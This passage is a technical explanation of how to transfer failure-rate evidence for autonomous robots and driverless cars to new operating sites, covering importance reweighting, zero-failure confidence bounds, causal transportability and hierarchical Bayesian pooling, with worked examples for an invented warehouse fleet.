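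Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated without failures in one city during autumn and winter. Its assessors want to know how far that record applies to spring and summer, when the car and the roads will be the same but rain, darkness and traffic will differ. The researchers object to the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it.

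One approach is to look for reasons to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Transport safety has a similar principle, "globally at least equivalent", and US regulation of medical devices has "substantial equivalence". In one hypothetical example, adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of a car's winter driving and 9 percent of its summer driving. The example therefore assumes 90 percent confidence that the car's failure probability is no higher in summer than in winter.

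The change in the share of adverse scenarios is more useful than a distance because it has a direction. If the share drops by five percentage points in summer, the total variation distance is at least 0.05, so the bound based on distance still allows the failure probability to rise by 5 percentage points or more. But if adverse scenarios are more dangerous and the failure probability in each kind of scenario stays the same, the drop rules out any rise.

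The second condition is the weak point. If adverse scenarios are ten times as likely as others to cause a failure, the drop in their share from 14 to 9 percent lowers the overall failure probability by about 20 percent. That benefit would disappear if low sun and extra cyclists made summer's adverse scenarios one and a half times as likely to cause a failure as winter's. The 90 percent confidence can't be calculated from the two percentages, so the assessors have to defend it with evidence about which scenarios are adverse and why.

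### Deciding what to share with site F

The managers can make a separate decision about each difference, as in the table below, instead of accepting or rejecting the fleet's evidence as a whole.

| Site F (invented) | Sites A to E (invented) | Decision about the old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Totes up to 10 kg | Up to 11 kg | Share fully |
| Trained staff nearby for 45% of hours | Nearby for 10% to 80% | Share after reweighting |
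| One attendant for every eight robots | One for every five or fewer | Share at a discount |
| Lorry drivers nearby for 15% of hours | None | Do not share |
| Floor gloss of 30 units | 5 to 15 units | Do not share until tests on the new floor |

Reweighting works for trained staff because the old sites have hours both with and without them. It can't correct for the small number of attendants, because no old site had so few. But the managers know that fewer attendants would probably raise the hazard rate, so they can reasonably keep the old evidence and give it less weight. Lorry drivers may behave very differently from trained staff, so the 15 percent of hours involving them needs a separate estimate or a barrier.

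The floor could invalidate all the other decisions because the robots drive on it whenever they operate. If reflections make the policy misjudge distances, even the evidence about light totes and trained staff would no longer apply. A few days of tests in one aisle, with a padded dummy in place of a person, could reveal a large effect on braking. If the tests found no large effect, the managers could start using the old evidence but give it less weight, since such a short test could still miss a doubling of the hazard rate.

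## Adjusting a measured rate to a new site's mix of conditions

Site F will have people near its robots much more often than the invented fleet did, so its managers can't use the fleet's average hazard rate unadjusted. They can reweight it by keeping the rate measured in each condition and averaging those rates according to site F's mix of conditions instead of the fleet's.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats will measure 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by each animal's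 share in Germany.

### The estimate for site F

The managers split the fleet's hours into conditions, divide events by hours in each one, and multiply each rate by site F's share.

| Invented fleet and site F | People nearby | Nobody nearby | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fleet hours | 8,400 | 28,600 | 37,000 |
| Fleet events | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Events per 1,000 hours | 1.43 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Share of fleet hours | 22.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
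| Expected share at site F | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Contribution to site F's rate | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

If condition $i$ had $n_i$ events in $T_i$ hours and will take up a share $Q_i$ of site F's hours, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\lambda_F = \sum_i Q_i \frac{n_i}{T_i}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda_F) \approx \sum_i Q_i^2 \frac{n_i}{T_i^2}.$$

The variance formula assumes Poisson counts. For site F, the standard error is 0.25 events per 1,000 hours, which gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4. Small counts scatter further upwards than downwards, and an interval that allows for this runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. The fleet average of 0.41 is at the bottom of the first interval and below the second. Neither interval accounts for any remaining differences between sites, and nor does the fleet's own interval.

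An average of 0.90 can also mislead the people who work beside the robots, because they face a rate of 1.43 whenever they are nearby, whatever the site's mix. If site F added night shifts with nobody around, until people were nearby for only 30 percent of the hours, its average rate would fall to 0.50 without making anyone safer. Wiesbrock gives a similar example of a hypothetical train that fails to detect people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in a hundred million. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in a hundred million, which meets the assumed requirement but hides the difference between the two groups. Managers should report the rate for each condition alongside the average.

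### Importance weights and effective sample size

Another way to do the same calculation is to give every recorded hour a weight. If condition $i$ took up a share $P_i$ of the old hours, its importance weight is

$$w_i = \frac{Q_i}{P_i}.$$

Each fleet hour with people nearby counts as 2.64 hours and each of the others as 0.52. The 12 events with people nearby then count as 31.7 and the other three as 1.6, and dividing the total by 37,000 hours gives 0.90 again. The weights are useful because they show how much information the adjustment loses. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the amount of unweighted data that would be as informative:

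$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i T_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 T_i} = \frac{37{,}000^2}{66{,}330} \approx 20{,}600 \text{ hours}.$$

Even 20,600 hours overstates the precision. The formula is accurate only if an hour in one condition adds as much random scatter as an hour in another, but the fleet's events are concentrated in the more heavily weighted hours. About 95 percent of site F's estimated rate comes from just 12 events. At a rate of 0.90, around 14,500 hours at site F itself would give the same standard error of 0.25, so 14,500 hours is a fairer measure of the estimate's precision.

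The effective sample size is still useful for spotting when a condition is rare in the old data. Suppose that 50 of the fleet's hours with people nearby had involved visiting lorry drivers, who will be nearby for 15 percent of site F's hours. Each of those 50 hours would count as 111 hours, and the effective sample size would drop to about 2,100. A single event with a driver nearby would add 3 per 1,000 hours to the estimate, more than three times the current total. If there were no such events, the hours with drivers would add nothing. The managers shouldn't rely on an estimate that depends so heavily on one event.

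### Upper limits when nothing has failed

The variance formula gives zero for a site with no recorded events, so such a site needs a different method. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) presents one developed for nuclear protection systems. Engineers correct such a system and restart its tests after any failure, so the final test record contains no failures.

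Suppose condition $i$ has an unknown rate $\lambda_i$ and the system has run in it for $T_i$ hours. The probability of a clean record is $e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i T_i}$. For 95 percent confidence, we rule out every combination of rates that would make this probability less than $\alpha = 0.05$. The combinations that remain satisfy

$$\sum_i \lambda_i T_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The worst of them for the new site puts all the risk in the condition where $Q_i/T_i$ is largest, because that condition is common at the new site relative to the hours of evidence about it. The upper limit is therefore

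$$\lambda_F \le \max_i\left(\frac{Q_i}{T_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If the invented fleet had completed all 37,000 hours without an event, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.08 per 1,000 hours. Site F's limit would be 0.21, higher by a factor of 2.64, which is the largest importance weight. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as reducing the number of relevant tests. For site F, 14,000 hours would count, made up of all 8,400 with people nearby and 5,600 of the others, to match the 60:40 mix that the managers expect.

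Using the effective sample size here would be unsafe. Dividing 3.0 by 20,600 hours gives a limit of 0.15 per 1,000 hours. But if the true rate were 0.36 with people nearby and zero otherwise, site F's rate would be 0.21, which is above that limit, and the fleet would still have a 5 percent chance of recording no failures. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that amounts to this mistake.

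In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which are of the rarest kind. The 95 percent limit is about 1 failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). If the rarest kind rises from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of demands, the limit rises to 40 per 1,000. Ehrenberger's formula gives about 6 per 1,000. The paper prints 2.07, which appears to omit the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Adding 300 successful tests of the rare kind, a tenth of the original number, would lower the limit to 2.2 per 1,000. A company that expects to open busier warehouses could collect extra robot hours around people before it knows the exact mix of conditions.

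### Crash benchmarks for driverless taxis

Waymo reweights human crash rates to judge whether its taxis crash less often than people would if they drove in the same places. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) divided three US counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell from police reports and traffic data. It then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by how many of Waymo's 21.9 million miles without a human driver were driven there.

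In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes 38 percent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because the taxis drove more in parts of the city where people crash more. The increase was 14 percent in the Phoenix area and 21 percent in Los Angeles. Comparing the taxis with the unadjusted rates would have made the taxis look worse than they were.

The adjustment depends on which events the analysts count. In Los Angeles, it raised the human rate of crashes with any reported injury by 34 percent but left the rate of serious-injury crashes almost unchanged. A warehouse operator therefore can't calculate an adjustment from common light contacts and apply it to injuries. The adjustment also changes as a service expands. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so adjusting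 for location at that stage lowered the human rate.

Time matters as well as place, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that analysts have lacked data on how many miles people drive at each hour. Chen and colleagues had to adjust for time separately, using older data from San Francisco, and this adjustment raised the rate of police-reported crashes by 7 percent. Multiplying the 38 and 7 percent increases together could give the wrong result if some streets are especially dangerous at night.

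Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes research that matches 127 million driverless miles to human driving by location, day and time. Humans drive only 1.5 percent of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but on weekends their crash rate in those hours is 2.5 to 6 times the average. The share of driving done overnight is four times as high for Waymo's cars as for humans. The study estimates that Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, with 53 percent of that difference occurring between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

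These adjustments use human crash rates to estimate another human crash rate, so they can't predict how the software's own rate will change between cities. In Waymo's published data for driving up to June 2026, the adjusted human rate for crashes with any reported injury was 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were 0.56, 0.86 and 0.67. San Francisco was the most dangerous city for human drivers, but Waymo's rate was highest in Los Angeles. Differences in crash reporting between cities may affect the human figures. Even so, site F's managers shouldn't use accident rates for human forklift drivers to adjust the robots' rate.

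### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The estimate of 0.90 for site F depends on three assumptions: the rate within each condition is the same there as in the fleet, the fleet has already operated in every condition that site F will have, and no unrecorded factor differs between the site and the fleet.

Rates may fail to carry over because a condition is too broad. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions until all cases within each are about equally likely to fail, though he concedes that this is hardly possible systematically. Suppose the fleet had 7 events in 7,000 hours with one person nearby, and 5 events in 1,400 hours with two or three people nearby. The rates are 1.0 and 3.6 per 1,000 hours. If site F's hours with people nearby are split equally between the two, its overall rate is 1.41, not the 0.90 estimated before the division. The finer division corrects the estimate but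 doubles its standard error to 0.49, because the rate for a third of site F's hours now depends on only 5 events. Further divisions would soon leave some conditions with no events.

Crash rates on the same kind of road can differ widely between cities. In *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo reports that human drivers on surface streets are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. Across 50 urban areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. Reweighting Boston's surface-street and freeway rates to match Memphis's mix of roads would therefore miss most of the difference between the two cities.

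Reweighting also fails if site F has a condition that never occurred at the old sites, because the importance weight is then infinite. Chen and colleagues left out about 0.01 percent of Waymo's miles because those miles fell in cells with no human traffic data, which could hardly have changed their results. Site F's managers can't leave out the lorry drivers, who will be nearby for 15 percent of the hours. The estimate of 0.90 treats them like trained staff. The robots also need a way to detect conditions that nobody anticipated.

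An unrecorded difference between sites is harder to notice. Suppose staff at sites A to E wear high-visibility vests, but staff at site F wear dark jackets because it is cold. The records show trained people within 3 metres at all six sites, so the calculation still gives 0.90. If the policy has learned to recognise people partly by their vests and is twice as dangerous around people in dark jackets, the true rate at site F is 1.76. More hours at sites A to E would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because everyone there wears a vest.

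### Choosing what to adjust for

Recording more variables doesn't solve the problem by itself, because adjusting for the wrong one can introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, provide a theory of when results from one population apply to another, which they call transportability. Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

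$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, and an asterisk marks New York. The term $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment to $x$, as in an experiment, instead of observing who receives it. For the invented fleet, $x$ is running the policy, $y$ is a hazardous event and $z$ is whether people are nearby, so this is the calculation that gave 0.90.

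Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the treatment's outcome but tends to increase with age. If New Yorkers have higher skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, adjusting for skill would create an error. The recorded data could be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

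An analyst could make the same mistake in a warehouse by using the number of staff on shift as a stand-in for the number of people near the robots. If site F has twice as many staff but the extra staff work in an upstairs office, adjusting for headcount would raise the estimate even though no more people are near the robots.

To work out which variables to use, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They then add a marker, $S$, pointing to everything that might work differently in the new population. A set of variables $Z$ is enough for the adjustment if, once we know $Z$ and the policy, $S$ provides no further information about the outcome:

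$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Z, X.$$

(They check this in the diagram after removing any arrows into $X$.) Suppose site F differs from the fleet only in its delivery schedule, which affects the hazard only by bringing more people near the robots. The managers can then record people nearby and ignore the schedule. Clothing affects whether the robot detects those people, so it needs its own entry.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), also by Bareinboim and Pearl, gives a procedure that finds a valid formula for any such diagram if one exists. Someone still has to draw the diagram correctly. If it leaves out vests, any adjustment the procedure produces will ignore them too.

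### Estimating site F's shares

The causal theory also affects which shares the managers should estimate. When a treatment changes $z$, Pearl and Bareinboim replace $P^*(z)$ with $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of $z$ under the treatment. Robots can change where people walk, since staff may avoid aisles with robots or gather around a stuck one. A count of people in site F's aisles before the robots arrive could therefore differ a lot from a count taken once they are working.

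The managers can use the fleet's records to see how planned staffing at the old sites related to hours with people within 3 metres of a robot. They can then use that relationship to turn shift rotas and delivery schedules into a forecast, which could give them the initial figure of 60 percent.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* describes a way to update such shares with counts from every vehicle in a fleet. If condition $i$ had occurred $o_i$ times and the vehicles report $u_i$ more occurrences, its new share is

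$$p_i' = \frac{o_i + u_i}{\sum_j (o_j + u_j)}.$$

The researchers simulated cars moving between two cities, using street maps of Chandigarh and Lübeck. Their program added tests in conditions that had become more common, to keep the estimated risk below a limit. It added almost no tests while the cars stayed in one city, more as they moved to the other, and fewer again as the new mix of conditions stabilized.

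Adding new counts to old ones works well for a fleet-wide average but poorly for one new site. Suppose people are nearby for 300 of site F's first 400 hours. Adding these to the fleet's 37,000 hours would raise the share only from 22.7 to 23.3 percent. The managers should keep site F's counts separate and combine them with their own forecast. If they treat the forecast of 60 percent as worth 100 hours of observation, the updated share is

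$$\frac{60+300}{100+400} = 72\%,$$

and the estimated hazard rate rises from 0.90 to 1.06 per 1,000 hours. Neighbouring hours tend to be alike, so a few busy weeks are weaker evidence than the same number of hours spread over a year.

The forecast doesn't need to be very precise, since an error of ten percentage points matters much less than the small number of events. The standard error would still be 0.25 if the share were known exactly, but another 8,400 hours with people nearby would probably cut it to about 0.18.

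Seasonal changes in the mix of conditions can matter more than an error in the yearly average. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues describe changing profiles as an established problem that existing models don't yet handle at the scale of self-driving cars, where new roads and roadworks keep altering the mix. A warehouse's mix can also change before Christmas. If temporary staff raise the share of hours with people nearby to 85 percent in December, site F's estimated rate that month is 1.23 per 1,000 hours, even if they are as well trained as everyone else.

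## Pooling failure data across the sites of a fleet

Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as the colour of the staff's jackets. But the five warehouses in the invented fleet differ in many unrecorded ways, so the spread of their hazard rates gives site F's managers some idea of how far a sixth warehouse's rate might be from the average.

### Separate estimates, complete pooling and partial pooling

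The managers could estimate each site's rate from its own events alone. Site C's rate would then be 1.20 per 1,000 hours, and site E's would be zero, which is not credible after only 2,000 hours. Site F would have no estimate. At the other extreme, complete pooling treats the five warehouses as one site with a rate of 0.41 per 1,000 hours.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where neither complete pooling nor separate estimates work well. A two-armed robot folded a T-shirt successfully in 13 of 20 trials. After the researchers reorganised their lab, the same policy failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions. If its success rate had still been 65 percent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Complete pooling gives 13 successes in 28 trials, or 46 percent, which doesn't describe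 the lab before or after the reorganisation. Separate estimates describe both but don't predict what would happen in a third setting. The most useful fact for predicting that is how much the rate changed between the first two.

Partial pooling estimates a site's failure rate by combining the site's own record with the average of all the sites. It gives the site's own record more weight if the site has more data or if failure rates vary more between sites.

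### The gamma-Poisson model

The usual way to do this is with a hierarchical model, which has one level for the events at each site and another for the differences between sites. If site $s$ has $n_s$ events in $T_s$ thousand hours, the model is

$$n_s \mid \lambda_s \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_s T_s), \qquad \lambda_s \sim \text{Gamma}(a, b).$$

The gamma distribution describes how hazard rates vary from site to site. Its mean is $a/b$ and its variance is $a/b^2$. Statisticians often choose it because it allows only positive rates and keeps the arithmetic simple. After observing $n_s$ events, the distribution for site $s$ is another gamma, with shape $a+n_s$ and rate $b+T_s$. Its mean is

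$$\frac{a+n_s}{b+T_s} = \frac{T_s}{b+T_s}\cdot\frac{n_s}{T_s} + \frac{b}{b+T_s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

The pooled estimate of a site's failure rate is a weighted average of the rate measured at that site and the average across sites. The table uses an illustrative gamma distribution with shape 2 and a rate parameter of 4 thousand hours, which has a mean of 0.50 events per 1,000 hours.

| Site (invented) | Own data only | 95% interval | Weight on own data | Partial pooling | 95% interval |
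|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.40 | 0.11 to 1.02 | 71% | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.83 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.90 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.73 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.44 to 2.61 | 56% | 0.89 | 0.38 to 1.60 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.73 | 75% | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.84 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.93 |

Every estimate moves towards 0.50, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. Site E, which has little data, rises from 0 to 0.33, and site C drops from 1.20 to 0.89. The calculation is equivalent to adding two imaginary events in 4,000 imaginary hours to each site's record, so a site with 4,000 real hours gets half its estimate from its own data.

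Analysts have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the same sites' data. Empirical Bayes methods choose the values that make the observed counts most likely. A full Bayesian analysis gives $a$ and $b$ prior distributions and averages over the plausible values, which usually produces wider intervals.

### Predicting the rate at a new site

Site F has no events or hours, so its estimate comes entirely from the distribution of rates between sites:

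$$p(\lambda_F \mid \text{data}) = \int\!\!\int \text{Gamma}(\lambda_F \mid a,b)\; p(a,b \mid \text{data})\, da\, db.$$

If the illustrative gamma distribution were exactly right, a new site's failure rate would have a mean of 0.50 per 1,000 hours and a 95th percentile of 1.19. Complete pooling gives a 95 percent upper limit of only 0.62, because that limit is for the average rate over the hours already worked. Under that distribution, about 29 percent of new sites would exceed the pooled limit.

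If each warehouse had ten times as many hours and events, the upper limit from complete pooling would drop to 0.46, and 45 percent of new sites would exceed it. The 95th percentile for a new site would stay at 1.19, because collecting more hours at existing warehouses doesn't reduce the variation between warehouses.

Spreading testing across more places can therefore be better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI models for robots, suggests that when results vary mostly between sites, testing more sites may be more valuable than retraining the same model from different random starting points. Adding sites can also be more useful than adding hours. Under the illustrative gamma, a total of 37,000 hours split equally between five sites would give a standard error of about 0.20 for the average site's estimated rate. Doubling the hours at those sites would lower the standard error to 0.18, but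 splitting the original 37,000 hours between ten sites would lower it to 0.16.

### Failures per attempt

For failures counted per attempt, a binomial distribution replaces the Poisson and a beta distribution replaces the gamma. If a site has $n_s$ failures in $m_s$ attempts, then

$$n_s \mid p_s \sim \text{Binomial}(m_s, p_s), \qquad p_s \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad E[p_s \mid n_s] = \frac{\alpha+n_s}{\alpha+\beta+m_s}.$$

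Suppose the example fleet's robots drop an average of one tote per 1,000 lifts, and the drop probability varies between sites as a beta distribution with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1{,}998$. A site that drops 6 totes in 2,000 lifts has a raw rate of 3 per 1,000, which partial pooling lowers to 2 per 1,000. For a new site, the 95th percentile of the drop rate is about 2.4 per 1,000. With failures this rare, a gamma-Poisson model that measures exposure in lifts would give almost the same answers. The beta-binomial model matters more for common failures, because its failure probabilities cannot exceed 1.

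Repeated trials at one site can provide less information about the average site than the same number of trials spread across sites. The survey *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. In a beta-binomial model, the variance of a count from $m$ attempts at one site is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times the binomial variance, where $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$ is the correlation between attempts. If $\rho$ is 0.1, twenty trials at one site provide about as much information about the average site as seven trials at seven different sites. The survey calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials per policy. With the same $\rho$, batches of 20 trials per site and different sites for each policy, it would take about 1,030.

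### Plant-to-plant variation in nuclear data

Nuclear engineers had the same problem, because a single plant has few failures of any one component. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) uses Bayes' theorem to update generic failure-rate distributions, derived from published information, with one plant's data. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) applies the theorem twice, first to develop the generic distribution and then to adapt it to a particular machine or system.

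*Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) calls Kaplan's procedure a "first cousin" of modern hierarchical models and reports that analysts used it in risk assessments for several US utilities. In a related offshore tradition, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2017) draws on methods from NASA and other industries.

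Kelly and Atwood's first example uses 23 sources of data on nuclear plants losing their outside power supply, with 29 events in about 332 years of operation. They fitted a gamma distribution with shape 2.1 and rate parameter 23 years, which has a mean of 0.09 events a year. Using this distribution lowers the estimate for a source with 5 events in 21.5 years from 0.23 to 0.16 events a year, and raises the estimate for one with no events in 26.3 years from 0 to 0.04.

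A full Bayesian analysis gave the same mean once Kelly and Atwood described the gamma distribution by its mean and relative spread instead of by $a$ and $b$. The estimates then settled within a few thousand steps. When the software drew random values of $a$ and $b$, they had still not settled after more than a million steps, because many pairs of values with the same ratio fit the data about equally well. The version with the mean and relative spread is probably the better starting point for fitting this model to a robot fleet.

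The paper's second example uses failure rates for digital control equipment, which vary enormously between sources. In this case, the choice of distribution greatly affects some results but not others.

| Estimated rate for a new source | Gamma | Lognormal, narrow prior on the spread | Lognormal, wide prior on the spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
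| 95th percentile | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The lognormal distribution has a heavier upper tail than the gamma, so it allows a few sources to have extremely high rates. Those few can raise the mean above the 95th percentile, as in the last column. The gamma can fit such large differences between sources only by making many rates almost zero, which leaves its mean too low. Earlier researchers based the narrow prior on the observed data. Kelly and Atwood advise against doing so because it excludes the largest plausible spreads.

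They recommend the median over the mean when sources vary this much, because it is more stable. The median is reasonable for describing a typical site, but a company with a hundred warehouses also needs the mean, since the expected number of injuries across the fleet depends on it. If the mean changes twelvefold with the choice of distribution, the company should report that range and investigate what makes the worst sites so bad.

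The choice between a gamma and a lognormal distribution matters much less for the invented fleet. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation as the illustrative gamma has a 95th percentile of 1.16 instead of 1.19.

### How little five sites reveal about variation

The spread of failure rates between sites is harder to establish. The table compares four assumptions about it, and the last column shows how likely the observed counts would be under each one, relative to the best-fitting gamma distribution.

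| Spread of site rates (invented fleet) | Mean | Site C | Site E | 95th percentile for a new site | Relative likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (complete pooling) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Gamma, shape 6, rate 14 (best fit) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gamma, shape 2, rate 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| Gamma, shape 1, rate 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.43 |

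(The first 95th percentile is the upper limit on the pooled rate. The others treat the gamma as known.)

The observed counts are less than two and a half times as likely under the best assumption as under the worst, which is very weak evidence for choosing between them. Yet the 95th percentile for a new site ranges from 0.62 to 1.50 across these assumptions. In a full Bayesian analysis, the prior for the spread between sites would therefore largely determine the answer. Using only the best-fitting gamma would give a 95th percentile of 0.75 and hide how much that figure depends on the assumption.

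A vague prior can also make predictions for a new site too uncertain to use. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted a hierarchical model to Waymo's crashes in four US metropolitan areas. With a common default prior for the spread between cities, the predicted crash rates for a new city covered several orders of magnitude. Jang halved the scale of that prior to get usable intervals. An insurer may have to do this to set a price, but much of the extra precision then comes from the analyst's judgement. Site F's managers could base their prior on how much hazard rates have varied between sites in other robot fleets, if they can find such data, and should also publish the results under a narrower and a wider prior.

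Analysts can also check the model by leaving out one site, fitting the model to the others and predicting the missing site's count. Without site C, the pooled rate is 0.28 per 1,000 hours. The four remaining rates differ by less than chance would usually produce, so the best-fitting model has no variation between sites. It predicts 1.4 events at site C and gives six or more a probability of 0.3 percent, compared with 11 percent under the illustrative gamma. All the evidence that the fleet's rates vary therefore comes from one warehouse, and a company that had opened only the other four might have concluded that its warehouses all had the same rate.

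Analysts can also simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real counts. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) did this for crash rates on stretches of road and found that its first model, which fixed how crashes increase with traffic and road length, fitted the extreme counts poorly. Estimating those relationships instead solved the problem and showed that crashes rise less than proportionally with both. The gamma-Poisson model also fixes the effect of exposure, by assuming that twice the hours bring twice the events. If a busier robot mostly meets people who have learned to avoid it, the sites with the most hours will seem safer than they would with a better measure of exposure.

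### Letting a site stand apart

Partial pooling lowers site C's estimated failure rate from 1.20 to 0.89. This is a sensible correction if the site's high count was partly bad luck, but if site C really is different from the other sites, the model understates the danger at that warehouse.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients, often with different cancers that share a mutation. A hierarchical model can combine the groups, but it may make the drug look effective in a group where it doesn't work. The exchangeability-nonexchangeability (EXNEX) model reduces this problem by giving each group some probability of not belonging with the others. For site rates, an equivalent model is

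$$\lambda_s \sim \pi\,\text{Gamma}(a,b) + (1-\pi)\,\text{Gamma}(a_0,b_0).$$

With probability $\pi$, the site's failure rate comes from the same distribution as the other sites' rates. Otherwise it comes from a separate, usually much wider distribution, and in that case the other sites' data don't affect its estimate.

*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) used simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. The threshold for success was set so that, if the drug worked for no group, each method would wrongly approve it for any given group 10 percent of the time. When the drug worked for exactly one group, the error rate for the others rose to 16.9 percent with an ordinary hierarchical model and 11.8 percent with EXNEX.

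A drug that works for four groups but not a fifth is the closest parallel to a fleet with four safe warehouses and one dangerous one. In that case, EXNEX wrongly classified the drug as effective for the fifth group 16.1 percent of the time. The ordinary model's error rates ranged from 21.6 to 42.1 percent when the drug worked for two, three or four groups. Estimating each group separately avoids these extra errors but is less likely to detect a drug that works. When the drug worked for all five groups, separate estimates detected the effect 88.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 92.2 percent for EXNEX.

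For the invented fleet, suppose each site has a 50 percent chance of belonging with the others, and otherwise its failure rate has a wide gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate 0.5. The table shows the effect on site C with its actual record and with a worse one.

| Site C's record (invented) | Own data only | Ordinary partial pooling | Mixture | Probability that C belongs with the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
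| 6 events in 5,000 hours | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 15 events in 5,000 hours | 3.00 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 4% |

Six events hardly change the 50 percent starting probability, so the estimate is a compromise. Fifteen events separate site C from the rest almost completely. Daniells and colleagues similarly found that the fixed starting probability makes EXNEX too slow to separate groups that differ. They therefore base the probability on how similar the groups' results are, and exclude any group whose response rate differs from every other group's by more than a cut-off.

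Their strictest version, with a cut-off of zero, kept error rates close to 10 percent in groups of equal size. With unequal groups, it was little or no better than separate estimates at detecting a drug that works. This is unsurprising, because groups of different sizes rarely have exactly the same response rate. In the invented fleet, it would let sites B and D share data but treat A, C and E separately.

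A site can also be unusual in only one respect. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* extends the method so that patient groups can share evidence about a drug's side effects but not its benefits, or the reverse. Similarly, a warehouse with heavy pedestrian traffic could use the fleet's data on dropped totes but not on collisions.

A new site, like an existing one, may differ from the rest of the fleet. With a 10 percent chance that site F doesn't belong with the others, the 95th percentile for its rate rises from 1.19 to about 1.4. With a 50 percent chance, it rises to 2.7. The 2.7 figure depends almost entirely on the wide distribution the analyst chose, because there are no data from any site on what an atypical warehouse is like. A mixture is therefore better at protecting site C's estimate than at predicting site F's rate.

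### Adding site attributes

The managers already know one way in which site F is unusual, since they expect people nearby for 60 percent of its hours. The 95th percentile of 1.19 is for a new site about which they know nothing, so they shouldn't use it for site F. They should instead put the attribute into the model and use partial pooling only for the differences that remain:

$$\lambda_s = u_s \sum_i w_{si}\lambda_i, \qquad u_s \sim \text{Gamma}(k,k).$$

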